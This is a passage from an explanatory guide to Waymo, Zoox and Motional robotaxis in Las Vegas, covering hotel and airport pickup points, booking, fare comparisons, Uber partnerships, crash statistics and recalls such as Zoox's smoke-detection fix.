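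Waymo has an agreement with The Venetian, one of the big resorts missing from Zoox's list. In October, Waymo called itself the official ride-hailing partner of The Venetian, the Raiders and Allegiant Stadium. It didn't say in that announcement where its vans stop at the resort, what else guests receive or whether other robotaxis may serve the property. A marked stop close to the lobby would be the most useful benefit, because The Venetian and its sister tower, the Palazzo, are enormous.

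Waymo promises riders "any destination they desire" within its service area, including places that aren't on Zoox's list. It may not drop them at the front door, however, because Waymo, like Zoox, needs somewhere to pull in. At resorts where Waymo has no agreement, riders will probably have to use the ordinary ride-hailing zone or walk from a nearby street.

Motional seems to rely on Uber's existing access. Its arrangements at the three resorts Uber named in March (Resorts World, Encore and the Westgate) don't look exclusive. Resorts World has other partners, and Zoox stops at Wynn, which shares an owner and a site with Encore. Motional's riders get no special lane or sign, but they board at places regular Uber customers may already know.

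By December, according to Focal News, Uber was saying that Motional's territory included the whole Resort Corridor, which suggests more hotel stops than those three. The companies don't seem to have published a new list, so an Uber customer at a hotel such as the Flamingo can only request a ride and see what the app offers.

### The stadium and the arena

Waymo's multi-year agreement with the Raiders and Allegiant Stadium dates from 13 August 2026. The Las Vegas Raiders called Waymo their "Official Ride-Hailing Partner", while Waymo (2026) used the title "Official Autonomous Ride-Hailing Partner", which leaves room for a separate deal with a company that uses human drivers. Neither partner announced a ban on other robotaxis.

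Waymo riders can use their dedicated area at games, concerts and other major events. They also have a chance at perks, including pregame field passes and an upgrade to VIP seats for one rider at each home game. The Raiders used the word "exclusive" for these perks, not for the right to drop people off.

The dedicated area should make a van easier to find, but it can't make up for a shortage of vans. Allegiant Stadium holds about 65,000 people for football, and if Waymo sent 40 vans with four passengers each, the first wave would carry 160 of them. Most fans will still need another way home, and those who want a Waymo may do better to wait until the crowd thins.

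A Zoox rider can get fairly close to the stadium by using the stop at Mandalay Bay or Luxor. From there, the usual route is a walk of perhaps 15 to 20 minutes along Hacienda Avenue, which crosses Interstate 15 on a bridge.

Zoox has the better position at T-Mobile Arena, home of the Vegas Golden Knights hockey team. The arena made Zoox its official ride-hailing company in December 2025, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Here's when Zoox will add T-Mobile Arena its robotaxi service area* (2025). Riders get a dedicated lane at the West VIP entrance. SportsTravel reports that the agreement also includes signs throughout the arena and exclusive perks for riders, and calls it the arena's first sponsorship by an autonomous ride-hailing company. Sponsors normally pay for the association, so these official titles are probably as much advertising as transport policy.

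The arena, which MGM Resorts owns jointly with the entertainment company AEG, also gave Zoox a connection to MGM almost a year before the wider agreement. It is unclear whether Waymo or Motional cars may use the arena's other entrances. Either way, their riders could get out at a nearby resort and walk, if the resort allows the stop.

### Harry Reid International Airport

Zoox began carrying passengers at the airport on 3 September 2026, after several months of testing and mapping with the Clark County Department of Aviation, whose consent every operator needs. It was the only robotaxi company there until Waymo followed on 21 October. James Chrisley, the county's director of aviation, welcomed both companies, and said at Zoox's launch that the service would help the airport learn how driverless cars can operate alongside its other transport.

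The airport has two terminals, 1 and 3. The table combines Zoox's stops, from AviationPros' *Zoox Launches First Fully Driverless Robotaxi Service at Las Vegas Airport*, with the stops Waymo announced in October. The places for ordinary Uber and Lyft rides come from Harry Reid International Airport's *Ride Share* page.

| Service | Terminal 1 pickup | Terminal 1 drop-off | Terminal 3 pickup | Terminal 3 drop-off |
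|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | Level 0, below baggage claim | Departures level | Level 0, outside baggage claim | Level 0, outside baggage claim |
| Waymo | Ground Zero level | Ground Zero level | Ground Zero level | Ground Zero level |
| Uber or Lyft with a human driver | Parking garage, Level 2 | Departures kerb | Parking garage, valet level | Departures kerb |
| Motional | No service | No service | No service | No service |

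"Ground Zero" is almost certainly another name for Level 0, so both robotaxi services probably pick up passengers on the same floor. Waymo calls its stops dedicated autonomous vehicle zones, and KTNV's *Zoox robotaxis now picking up and dropping off travelers at Harry Reid* reported that the airport had put up signs to Zoox's stops.

Arriving passengers can reach these pickup spots more easily than the ones human drivers use. At Terminal 1, an ordinary Uber passenger takes a lift up from baggage claim and crosses a pedestrian bridge to the parking garage. At Terminal 3, the passenger crosses a bridge and goes back down to the valet level. A robotaxi passenger at Terminal 1 only has to go down from baggage claim, and the Zoox stop at Terminal 3 is just outside baggage claim.

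For departures, however, Zoox is more convenient. It drops Terminal 1 passengers beside the check-in area, as ordinary Uber and Lyft drivers do, while Waymo leaves them on the Ground Zero level, so they have to take their luggage upstairs. This is a minor nuisance for most people but a bigger problem for someone with heavy bags or little time.

Zoox and Waymo differ more in who can ride. Anyone can download the Zoox app after landing and request a car, but Waymo opened the airport only to riders it had already admitted. A first-time visitor who joins Waymo's waiting list after landing will probably need another ride that day.

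When Zoox launched at the airport, it offered rides to several Strip resorts, the Convention Center and the Sphere. Waymo will take a passenger anywhere in its service area, which did not reach Downtown when the service opened. Zoox has served Downtown since November, though it is unclear whether a passenger can travel there directly from the airport.

Neither company announced separate airport hours or an airport fee when it started service there. If Zoox keeps to its usual hours, it has no cars running between 3 a.m. and 6 a.m., so passengers can't take it to the earliest flights. Someone with a 7 a.m. departure could easily miss the flight by relying on the first Zoox of the day.

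Luggage is another limit. Zoox passengers put their bags on the cabin floor, which has room for roughly one piece each when the car is full. Four people with two large suitcases each would need a second vehicle.

The supply of cars may be the most serious limit. Las Vegas Then and Now reported a 35-minute wait for a Zoox from the airport to Bellagio. One trip can't establish a typical wait, but it shows that the wait can be long compared with the short drive. KTNV saw dozens of people taking rides on the first day, and even a few dozen passengers could occupy much of Zoox's Las Vegas fleet.

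Motional's absence from the airport is easier to understand because it had only a handful of driverless cars in December. Airport trips would have taken them away from the hotels and shopping districts where Uber was introducing the service. These trips would also need the aviation department's permission.

### One journey: Terminal 1 to The Venetian

Suppose a visitor lands at Terminal 1 with one suitcase and a reservation at The Venetian.

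Waymo is the most direct choice if the visitor already has access. The visitor goes down to the Ground Zero level, boards at the autonomous vehicle zone and rides to The Venetian, which is inside the service area and has an agreement with Waymo. The app should show the exact drop-off point. If it offers more than one, the one nearest the visitor's hotel tower could save a long indoor walk.

Zoox can take the same visitor most of the way. The visitor boards on Level 0, below baggage claim, but has to choose another destination unless Zoox has added The Venetian to its stops. One option is the Sphere, which is right behind the resort and connected to it by a pedestrian bridge. If the bridge is closed, the visitor can walk from Wynn, the next large resort to the north. Either way, the visitor has to pull a suitcase for perhaps 10 or 15 minutes, which may be unpleasant in July.

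Motional can't take a visitor from Terminal 1 to The Venetian. A visitor who requests an ordinary UberX there should expect a human driver, who picks up on Level 2 of the parking garage and can drop the visitor at The Venetian's own ride-hailing zone. The Uber app also sells Zoox rides in Las Vegas, but it is unclear whether these include trips from the airport.

Waymo and Zoox are more evenly matched on the trip home. Waymo picks the guest up at The Venetian but stops below the check-in area at Terminal 1. Zoox stops beside check-in, but the guest first has to walk to the Sphere or Wynn.

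## How are rides booked, and what do they cost?

Riders who want to be sure of a robotaxi have to book in Waymo's or Zoox's own app, because Uber gives its customers only a chance of getting one. Uber charges nothing extra when it assigns a robotaxi, which may make it the cheapest way to ride in a Zoox. Only one rider seems to have published what they paid for a robotaxi trip in Las Vegas, $28 for a Zoox from the airport to Bellagio. That was a few dollars more than a standard Uber or Lyft and slightly less than a taxi, counting tips for their drivers.

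### Booking a Waymo

Once Waymo has admitted riders from its waiting list, they can book through its app. They enter a destination, see an estimated fare, check the details and tap "Request car". The app accepts stored cards, Apple Pay and Google Pay. It also automatically applies any Waymo Cash, the company's ride credit, to the next trip. The credit expires after 90 days.

The doors can unlock automatically as the rider walks up if Bluetooth and the right setting are on. Otherwise, the rider presses a button in the app. According to Waymo, a car normally waits up to five minutes while the app counts down, but it may have to leave sooner on a busy road. Uber gives Motional's riders seven minutes.

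The person who books a Waymo must be there to unlock the doors and must stay for the whole trip, so nobody can book a ride for someone else to take alone. A hotel concierge, for example, can't order one for a guest.

During the ride, passengers can add up to four stops for a small fee, and the app shows the new price each time. If the drop-off spot is awkward, they can tell the car to pull ahead and find another nearby.

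Some of Waymo's rules matter more in Las Vegas because of its nightlife. Waymo charges passengers who are sick in the car $50 if they report it during the ride, or $100 for a first offence if they don't. The lower fee doesn't apply to smoking. These are Waymo's general rules, and several are older than the Las Vegas service, so the app is the best place to check current fees.

### Booking a Zoox

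To take a Zoox, a rider downloads the app, creates an account, goes to one of the company's stops and requests a ride from there. According to KTNV, the app gives an estimated wait and shows the full price before booking.

As the vehicle approaches, the rider can identify it by the licence plate number in the app. Riders can also choose the colour of its accent lights, which helps when several identical Zoox vehicles arrive together. According to Las Vegas Then and Now, the rider then taps "Open doors" in the app, gets in, taps "Close doors" and presses "Start ride" on the screen inside.

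Passengers can get help from a remote support team through the app or a button on the vehicle's screen, Fox News' *The one thing that’s free in Las Vegas* reported when the service was new. After the trip, the app sends a summary and asks for feedback.

### Getting a robotaxi through Uber

When a customer in Las Vegas requests an UberX, Uber Electric, Uber Comfort or Uber Comfort Electric, Uber may assign a Motional or Zoox vehicle. Uber has no separate option for ordering a robotaxi. For Zoox, Technopolis News also lists Wait & Save, a cheaper option for people who can wait longer.

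Customers can improve their chances of getting a robotaxi by turning on autonomous rides under Ride Preferences in the app's settings. A match isn't guaranteed, because the trip also has to suit one of the robotaxi services. For example, Motional's driverless service stops at 10 p.m., and a trip to a house in Henderson is outside both companies' territory.

Uber presumably lets customers switch to a human driver after matching them with a Zoox, as it does with Motional. People who would rather not ride in a driverless car may want to read the notification before tapping through it.

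Riders use the Uber app to unlock a Motional car and get help. Uber also handles the payment, so a visitor with an Uber account doesn't have to give card details to another company.

This makes Uber the easiest choice for people who mainly want to get somewhere. If no robotaxi is available, they get a human driver without opening another app. Someone who came to Las Vegas hoping to try a driverless car will do better with Zoox, which is open to everyone and lets riders order one directly.

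### How the companies set their fares

Zoox charges a base fare plus amounts for distance and time. It may also add taxes and a fee at certain places, such as the airport, the Sphere and T-Mobile Arena. Zoox bases the price shown at booking on the best route and doesn't charge more if the vehicle takes a longer one.

Zoox has not published the amounts in this formula. It declined to give more details when it announced paid rides, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon's Zoox to Levy Fares* (2026). A spokesperson told InsideEVs that fares would work this way "to begin", so the system could change later.

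Zoox said it aims to match the prices of other ride-hailing companies' "comfort" tier, which offers newer and roomier cars. That tier usually costs 20% to 40% more than a standard ride, according to a Reuters story carried by the radio station WDEZ.

Carscoops' *Zoox Robotaxi Skips The Human Driver* (2026) found this odd, because robotaxis were supposed to make rides cheaper by removing the driver. But Zoox has only about 50 vehicles in the city, so it has little reason to undercut Uber. A lower price would mostly attract riders it has no room for. Zoox also has to recover the cost of designing and building its own vehicle, and some tourists will pay extra for the novelty. Carscoops expects the novelty to wear off, which is probably true for local residents, but first-time riders arrive in Las Vegas every day.

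Waymo's method is similar. Waymo's *Trip pricing* lists distance, time and a minimum price as the main parts of every fare. As with Zoox, an unexpected detour doesn't raise the price. Waymo also considers demand, so the same trip can cost more on a Saturday night than on a Tuesday morning. It may add airport access fees and tolls, and may charge riders who cancel late or don't show up. Zoox's public description doesn't mention demand, but Zoox could still charge more at busy times.

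TechSpot says Waymo's first paid rides in Las Vegas were in September, but no dated fare from the city seems to have been published since. Waymo's prices in other cities are a poor guide because they depend on local demand and fees. The dependable way to find the fare for a trip is to enter it in the app and check the estimate.

Uber's promise of "no additional cost" means that a customer pays the ordinary price for the chosen ride category. That price still goes up when many people want rides at once.

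The same Zoox ride can cost different amounts depending on the app. Zoox aims to charge comfort-tier fares in its own app, while a customer who requests an UberX and gets a Zoox should pay the UberX price. If comfort rides cost 20% to 40% more than standard ones, the Uber customer would pay about 17% to 29% less for the same trip. However, requesting an UberX doesn't guarantee a Zoox, and location fees could change the price difference.

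The companies must file their rates with the Nevada Transportation Authority before they take paying passengers, so exact figures should exist, but the filings don't seem to be available online.

### A worked example: the airport to Bellagio

A writer for Las Vegas Then and Now paid $28 for a Zoox ride from Harry Reid International Airport to Bellagio, and says an Uber or Lyft usually costs about $20 before the tip for the same trip. The article is undated, but the ride must have taken place in September or October 2026, after Zoox began serving the airport.

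Taxis charge a flat fare each way between the airport and the Strip hotels. The Nevada Taxicab Authority's *Airport / Strip Zone Fares* (2026) sets the Bellagio fare at $25.25, as revised on 12 January. The table adds a 20% tip for rides with a human driver.

| Ride | Fare | Tip at 20% | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard Uber or Lyft, human driver | About $20 | $4 | About $24 |
| Zoox, booked in its own app | $28 | None | $28 |
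| Comfort-tier Uber or Lyft, human driver (estimate) | $24 to $28 | $4.80 to $5.60 | About $29 to $34 |
| Taxi | $25.25 | $5.05 | $30.30 |
| Waymo | No published fare | None | Unknown |

Adding the 20% to 40% premium to the $20 fare gives an estimated comfort-tier fare of $24 to $28. The $28 Zoox ride was at the top of that range before tips, but slightly cheaper than a comfort ride after tips.

The figures for this trip in Las Vegas Then and Now don't support its conclusion that Zoox is "essentially at parity" with Uber and Lyft once a rider counts the tip. A passenger would have to add a tip of $8, or 40%, to the $20 fare to match Zoox's $28 price. The comparison with taxis holds up better, since a tip of $2.75, or about 11%, brings the taxi to $28.

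These totals are inexact because some may leave out taxes and airport fees. Zoox shows riders the full price before booking, so its $28 probably includes both. The taxi figure is a base price, and extra charges may apply. The $20 for Uber or Lyft is one person's estimate of a fare that changes with demand, and it may leave out some fees.

The results could also differ for other hotels, because the taxi fare falls to $21.25 for Luxor, Mandalay Bay and the MGM Grand, and rises to $29.25 for Wynn, Resorts World and Fontainebleau. Zoox stops at all six but has not published its prices for them. When a big convention pushes up prices in the apps, the flat taxi fare may be the best deal because it doesn't change with demand.

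All these prices are per vehicle, so four friends sharing the $28 Zoox ride would pay $7 each if their luggage fits.

A robotaxi booked through Uber could in theory cost less than every option in the table, at about $20 with no tip. But Motional doesn't go to the airport, and Uber may not sell Zoox rides there.

### How long riders wait

The 35-minute wait for the $28 Zoox ride seems to be the only specific wait time published for a paid robotaxi ride in Las Vegas.

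Neither Waymo nor Motional appears to have published waiting times for Las Vegas. Waymo offers priority pickups to members of Waymo Premier, an invitation-only program with a monthly fee, but the company doesn't specify in its notice which cities have it. Priority pickups don't add vans, so in a small fleet they would shorten members' waits partly by making other riders wait longer.

Uber's customers may never get a robotaxi, but they can still get a ride if none is nearby. For someone with a flight to catch, that matters more than a small difference in price.

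### What Uber gains from having many suppliers

Singh (2026) recounts in *Uber Quit Building Robotaxis. Now It Wants Every Robotaxi on Uber* that Uber once thought it had to develop its own self-driving system to survive. It now wants developers to compete to supply the cars while it keeps control of the relationship with passengers, booking, dispatch and payment. By November 2026 it had more than 30 partners in autonomous technology, including makers of delivery robots and drones, though some had yet to start commercial service.

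Having many suppliers protects Uber if one fails. If Motional stopped carrying the public again, as it did in 2024, Uber's Las Vegas customers would still have Zoox vehicles and human drivers, and many might not notice. Competition between suppliers should also help Uber negotiate better terms.

In a forecast to reporters, Uber president Andrew Macdonald said autonomous vehicles have "a trajectory to being a more profitable business" for the company than rides with human drivers. Uber doesn't pay a driver for a robotaxi trip, but it must pay the robotaxi company, which has to cover the cost of expensive equipment.

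Uber is vulnerable because it doesn't own the self-driving technology. A supplier can use Uber to introduce its cars to the public, then sell rides directly to the people who liked them. Zoox already has an app it could use to do this.

### What Zoox and Motional gain from Uber

A robotaxi company needs enough passengers to keep its costly vehicles busy. Zoox has its own app, but visitors on a short trip have to hear about the service and download the app before they can ride. Many visitors already have Uber on their phones. Aicha Evans, Zoox's chief executive, described them in Quartz as people who "already know and love the convenience of riding with Uber".

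Zoox had never sold rides through another company's platform before its partnership with Uber. The companies announced the partnership in March and planned to start in the summer, but the first rides came on 16 November. They did not reveal how they would divide the revenue, according to Bloomberg Government's *Uber Strikes Deal With Amazon’s Zoox to Offer Robotaxi Rides* (2026).

Suppose, for illustration, that Uber keeps a quarter of a $20 UberX fare. Zoox then receives $15 for a trip that might bring in $24 to $28 through its own app. That is worth taking if the vehicle would otherwise sit empty at a hotel, but it's a poor deal at 11 p.m. on a Saturday, when Zoox could fill the vehicle through its own app. If the contract works anything like this, Uber customers should have the best chance of getting a Zoox at quiet times. The companies may have agreed to different terms, such as a fixed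 payment for each trip or hour.

Selling through Uber makes even more sense for Motional, which has only a handful of driverless cars. If Motional used its own app, customers would find no cars available for most of the day, and many would delete the app. Uber can offer those few cars to customers who are in the right place and send everyone else a human driver. Laura Major, Motional's chief executive, told The New York Times that the company wanted people to get its rides "in an ordinary way", through a service they already used. Motional says it also used feedback from Uber's customers to prepare for driverless rides during the months when its cars had safety operators.

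This convenience makes Motional dependent on Uber. Motional can't easily offer regular customers a discount or move them to another service, because they are Uber's customers. The companies' ten-year agreement gives Motional some security, but Uber now has another robotaxi supplier in Las Vegas, and Motional has no other way to sell rides there.

### Why Waymo sells directly in Las Vegas

Waymo's arrangement with Uber has varied by city. In Phoenix, Waymo began offering rides through Uber in October 2023 while keeping its own app, and Waymo (2023) presented the Uber option as one more way to get a ride. In Austin, it later made its cars available only on Uber. Uber also cleans and maintains Waymo's cars in Austin and Atlanta. In Las Vegas, Waymo and Uber compete for the same passengers.

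Waymo doesn't seem to have explained this choice publicly, but its long waiting list may be the reason. Uber mainly offers a robotaxi company a large supply of customers, and Waymo already had far more than it could carry.

Selling directly also lets Waymo keep the whole fare, choose whom to admit first, offer credits and memberships, and use the partnership with the Raiders to bring people into its own app. Waymo's national network should make selling directly more valuable over time. Someone who uses Waymo at home in Los Angeles or Phoenix may look for it on a weekend in Las Vegas, and once the service is open to everyone, that person won't need Uber to find it.

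There is also a good case for offering rides through Uber. A company that sells only its own rides must either buy enough vans for the rush after a show or game, and leave them idle at other times, or turn customers away. Uber can cover that rush with a few robotaxis and hundreds of human drivers. It can also help run a fleet, as it does for Waymo in Austin and Atlanta.

Waymo can accept that disadvantage while its fleet is small, because the vans should have little trouble finding passengers at most hours. If the fleet gets anywhere near the 1,000 vehicles Waymo's permit allows, the company would need many more riders on slow weekday mornings, and sharing fares with Uber might be worthwhile to reach its customers. Waymo could add Uber without giving up its own app, as it did in Phoenix.

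Uber's mix of human-driven and autonomous cars helps passengers most in bad weather. Macdonald argued that human drivers will remain important because they can keep working when autonomous vehicles can't. When wind or heavy rain takes the robotaxis off the road, Uber customers can still request a ride as usual, while people who rely on Waymo or Zoox will have to find another service.

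## How safe are the services, and what has gone wrong?

Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, according to the company's analysis of five other metropolitan areas. The data end before Waymo opened to the public in Las Vegas, and its small fleet there can't yet have driven enough for a reliable local rate. Zoox and Motional don't seem to have published comparable figures. The best-known failure in the city came in June 2026, when a Zoox vehicle drove into a smoky fire scene and the company recalled its whole fleet.

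### Waymo's record in other cities

On 24 September 2026, Waymo published an analysis of the more than 270 million miles its cars had driven without a human driver by the end of June. The cars had been in 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have been in over the same distance, a reduction of 82%. For crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, the reduction was 95%.

If 841 fewer injury crashes is a reduction of 82%, human drivers would have had about 1,026 over the same 271.3 million miles, and Waymo had about 185. That is roughly 3.8 injury crashes per million miles for humans and 0.7 for Waymo. Waymo's safety data page lists 3.77 and 0.67, along with separate figures for each area.

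| Area | Waymo's driverless miles (millions) | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| All five | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

Waymo's rate varies much less across areas than the human rate. San Francisco's reduction is so large partly because the human benchmark there is more than three times as high as in Phoenix. Las Vegas would need its own benchmark, because the average of these five areas could be far from the correct figure there.

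Waymo reported 55 fewer serious crashes, a 95% reduction, which implies about 58 for human drivers and only three for its own cars. A count that small could be low partly by chance. But even if Waymo's true average over that distance were nine, about the highest plausible value given three observed crashes, the reduction would still be around 85%.

### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

The human crash rates used for comparison are based on police crash records and state estimates of how far people drive in the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo includes only data for passenger vehicles on surface streets, leaving out freeways because it has driven few miles on them so far.

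It then counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver crashed after 100. A robotaxi that hits someone else's car after 100 miles has the same record as each of those drivers, but it would look twice as bad compared with a rate of one crash per 200 miles.

Waymo also raises the human injury rate to account for crashes not reported to police, which federal researchers estimate make up 32% of injury crashes. Finally, it weights each part of a city in the benchmark by the share of Waymo's driving done there, because ride-hailing cars spend much of their time in dense districts, which usually have more crashes per mile than quiet ones.

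Waymo's data in this comparison come from the crash reports it must file with NHTSA. A crash counts if anyone involved was allegedly hurt, inside or outside the Waymo, no matter who caused it. Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its vehicle or the vehicle was legally parked, because police data leave out such vehicles too. This makes the two sides consistent, but it also means that if a Waymo stops in an odd place and two other cars collide while avoiding it, the crash doesn't count against Waymo.

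### What critics question, and how Waymo answers

Some safety advocates called the data incomplete when Waymo published an earlier version of the analysis, according to *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026). Waymo is evaluating its own driving, which is an obvious concern. The company answers that peer-reviewed journals have published its methods and that anyone can download the mileage and crash list and repeat the calculation. NHTSA can also take action against a company that reports inconsistently.

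This is a good answer to the suspicion that Waymo hides crashes, but a less complete one to doubts about the method, since Waymo chose that too. The easiest choice to check is the correction for unreported crashes. If Waymo applies it in the usual way, by dividing the police figure by 0.68, removing it would lower the human rate from 3.77 to about 2.6 and the reduction from 82% to 74%. The result doesn't depend on that one assumption, because Waymo also finds an 82% reduction in crashes where an airbag went off in any vehicle, and that comparison uses no such correction.

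Another objection is that the human average is easy to beat because it includes drunk drivers, people looking at their phones and old cars without modern safety equipment. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody has a reliable count of the miles people drive sober and attentive. It offers one tougher comparison, a study of insurance claims led by the reinsurer Swiss Re. Across 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall, and 90% fewer than drivers of recent-model cars.

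Newer cars therefore explain very little of the gap. But the study doesn't isolate careful drivers, and someone in Las Vegas is usually choosing between a robotaxi and a professional driver. Waymo says no public data is good enough to compare its robotaxis with taxi or ride-hailing drivers.

Robotaxis also drive empty between trips, which could lower their injury rates because there are no occupants to hurt. Waymo points out that it also counts injuries to people outside the car, and that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard. The airbag figures would show little improvement if empty seats were the main explanation, so this objection is probably minor.

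Some gaps remain, and Waymo acknowledges most of them:

- It doesn't report deaths separately, because it has not driven far enough to draw a conclusion. Americans die on the roads at a rate of a little over one per 100 million miles.
- The benchmark doesn't adjust for time of day. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, so if Waymo drives more at night than most people do, the comparison is slightly unfair to Waymo.
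- The totals combine different generations of hardware and software. Most of the miles come from the older Jaguars, while most of the Las Vegas fleet consists of Ojais.

### Why Las Vegas has no reliable rate yet

Waymo has apparently not published its Las Vegas mileage, so this estimate assumes that its vehicles there drive as much as the fleet average. According to Waymo, the whole fleet was driving over 4 million miles a week earlier in 2026. Miller (2026) reported in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* that the company's June recall covered nearly 4,000 vehicles. The average was therefore about 1,000 miles per vehicle per week. At that rate, fifty vehicles would have covered 600,000 miles in the 12 weeks after the public launch. The real figure may be lower because traffic on the Strip is slow.

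Over 600,000 miles, human drivers would have about 2.3 injury crashes at the five-area benchmark rate, and Waymo would have 0.4 at its own average rate. A fleet that drives as well as Waymo does elsewhere would have about a two-in-three chance of no injury crashes over that distance, but a fleet no better than the average human driver would still have about a one-in-ten chance.

We would learn even less from one crash, which would be statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.04 to 9.3 per million miles. That range includes Waymo's average and rates more than double the human benchmark. Serious-injury crashes are rarer still. Human drivers would be expected to have only about 0.13 of them over that distance, so having none would be almost no evidence of safety.

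The comparison should become clearer after about 3 million miles, when the expected numbers would be 11 for human drivers and two for Waymo. Fifty vehicles together would need more than a year to drive that far.

A Waymo van and an SUV collided in July, before the public launch. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Zeekr Rt) was involved in a crash* reproduces Waymo's report to NHTSA. According to the report, the van was driving itself, signalling right and slowing for a stop sign, when the SUV came up from behind and began to move right. The SUV's front left side hit the van's rear right side. The SUV then struck a utility pole, rolled back and hit the van again. Both people in the SUV were taken to hospital, the driver with serious injuries.

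If Waymo had driven 200,000 miles in the city by then, this one crash would give a rate of five serious crashes per million miles, compared with a human benchmark of 0.21. But Waymo says its van was doing what a careful driver would do before a turn. That is the company's own account, but the sequence of impacts makes it hard to blame the van for much.

Waymo has also had the least success avoiding crashes of this type. Across the five areas, it had 96% fewer injury crashes than human drivers when vehicles met at intersections, but only 48% fewer when the front of one vehicle hit the rear of another. These crashes made up almost half of its total. Software can keep a car from running a red light, but it has fewer ways to avoid a driver who is following too closely.

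### What Zoox has published

Zoox's main public document on safety describes its method. Zoox (2026) says it aims to be "significantly safer than a human driver". Its engineers look for hazards in the hardware, software and daily operations, including faults that appear only when those parts interact. They estimate the risk that remains after each safeguard, then add the estimates to compare the total with the target.

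This is a sensible way to design a vehicle and can reveal problems before anyone gets hurt, but the total is a prediction. Zoox had driven more than 3 million miles by August 2026. At the human benchmark rate, drivers would have had about 11 injury crashes over that distance. That is enough for a rough comparison with human drivers, but Zoox doesn't seem to have published one, or to have reported its Las Vegas mileage separately.

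### Crashes, a fire and five recalls

When a company recalls its robotaxis, it tells NHTSA about a safety defect and corrects it, often by sending new software to every vehicle. The vehicles usually don't have to go to a garage. The recall count includes every vehicle that had the faulty software, which can be the whole fleet even if the fault caused a problem in only one.

| Recall | Problem | Vehicles | Remedy |
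|---|---|---:|---|
| Zoox, May 2025 | Could wrongly predict what a car approaching from the side would do | 270 | New software |
| Zoox, December 2025 | Could cross the centre line near intersections | 332 | New software |
| Waymo, June 2026 | Could drive past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones | Nearly 4,000 | Waymo had suspended freeway trips in May while it worked on the software |
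| Zoox, July 2026 | Could fail to detect and respond to heavy smoke | 105 | New software |

The first of these recalls followed a crash in Las Vegas on 8 April 2025. A car approached the road slowly from a driveway, and an empty Zoox vehicle predicted that the car would pull out. The Zoox slowed and steered right to go around it, but the car stopped. The Zoox braked hard and still hit it. Nobody was hurt, and Zoox paused its driverless operations while it investigated. The 2025 recalls covered more vehicles than the 105 in Zoox's fleet a year later, probably because the recalls included test cars.

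The fire was more worrying, even though the reports don't mention a collision. On 20 June 2026, a Zoox vehicle drove into an emergency scene obscured by smoke, according to Barmann's *Zoox Recalls Autonomous Taxis After One Drives Into Active Smoke* (2026). Moriarty's *Zoox CEO says autonomous vehicles need regulation* (2026) places the incident in Las Vegas. Firefighters had to put out cones, according to the headline of Carscoops' *Firefighters Had To Cone Off The Fire* (2026). A vehicle in the wrong place can block a hose or a fire engine and take up time that crews need for the fire.

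Smoke is difficult for a driving system because laser pulses bounce off the particles and cameras lose contrast. The software also has to ignore harmless vapour, such as exhaust on a cold morning or steam from a drain, so that the car doesn't keep braking unnecessarily. A person who sees thick smoke and flashing lights immediately understands that the road ahead is dangerous, even without seeing an obstacle.

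Zoox had updated all 105 vehicles by the time the recall became widely known in mid-July, according to Ubergizmo's *Amazon’s Zoox Recalls Entire Robotaxi Fleet to Fix Smoke Detection Flaw* (2026). The fix required only new software, so the sensors were presumably already collecting the necessary information. It is harder to know how well the fix works in a real fire, since fires are rare and each looks different.

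The recall came at an awkward time for Zoox. Campbell (2026) noted in *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxis may be confused by smoke* that NHTSA had recently called on the whole industry to improve how its cars behave in emergencies. Less than two weeks after the recall made the news, the agency gave Zoox permission to charge fares. On the day paid rides began, Zoox's chief executive, Aicha Evans, answered questions about the fire on Fox Business and said that autonomous vehicles need regulation.

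NHTSA had also opened an inquiry in 2024 after motorcyclists ran into the back of two Toyota Highlanders that had braked suddenly while Zoox's system was driving. Zoox recalled 258 vehicles in 2025 and changed the software, and the agency closed the case. This case was separate from the agency's long inquiry into whether the Zoox vehicle met federal equipment standards.

Waymo's recall came after several of its cars drove past signs closing a ramp and into freeway construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. The immediate risk in Las Vegas is small if Waymo's trips there stay off the freeways, as they appear to, but surface streets have roadworks too. The mistake resembles Zoox's at the fire, because in both cases the car kept going when the usual map of the road no longer showed where it was safe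 to drive.

### Since August 2026

Since Zoox began charging fares in August, there seem to have been no detailed public reports of any of the three services' cars in Las Vegas being involved in a crash with serious injuries or blocking fire engines or ambulances.

This is only mildly reassuring. NHTSA releases crash reports after a delay, so the public record for the autumn is incomplete. A car that gets stuck outside a casino for ten minutes without hitting anything may never appear in crash data. Zoox has to tell NHTSA about inappropriate stops as a condition of its exemption, but those reports may not be public. By early December, Motional had been running without safety operators for only a few days.

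Blocked traffic deserves more attention than it gets in the published safety figures. Waymo counts a crash when another vehicle hits one of its stopped cars, but its analysis doesn't measure how long a stopped car delays an ambulance. A company could therefore have an excellent crash rate and still cause serious problems for emergency crews.

### What remote staff can do when a car gets stuck

Waymo says its remote workers give the driving system extra information in unusual situations. For example, if police close a lane outside a resort and an officer waves traffic through a gap in the cones, a remote worker can tell the car which gap the officer means. Motional's staff also advise the cars without driving them.

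Critics sometimes argue that a car that needs this help isn't really autonomous. Waymo answers that remote assistance has always been part of its design, and that an outside audit found the programme in line with good industry practice. For a passenger, the label matters less than the crash rate, which covers the cars as they operate with remote workers available. The bigger concern is that many cars may need help at once, for instance when a concert ends and the crowd closes streets around the arena. The companies don't seem to have published how often their Las Vegas cars ask for assistance or how long they wait for an answer.

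Remote assistance has another weakness, which matters more in an emergency. It usually begins when the car detects a problem, so better remote staff can't fully make up for a car that misses one. A car that fails to detect smoke, for example, may not request help, and it may already be among the firefighters by the time a person looks at the cameras.

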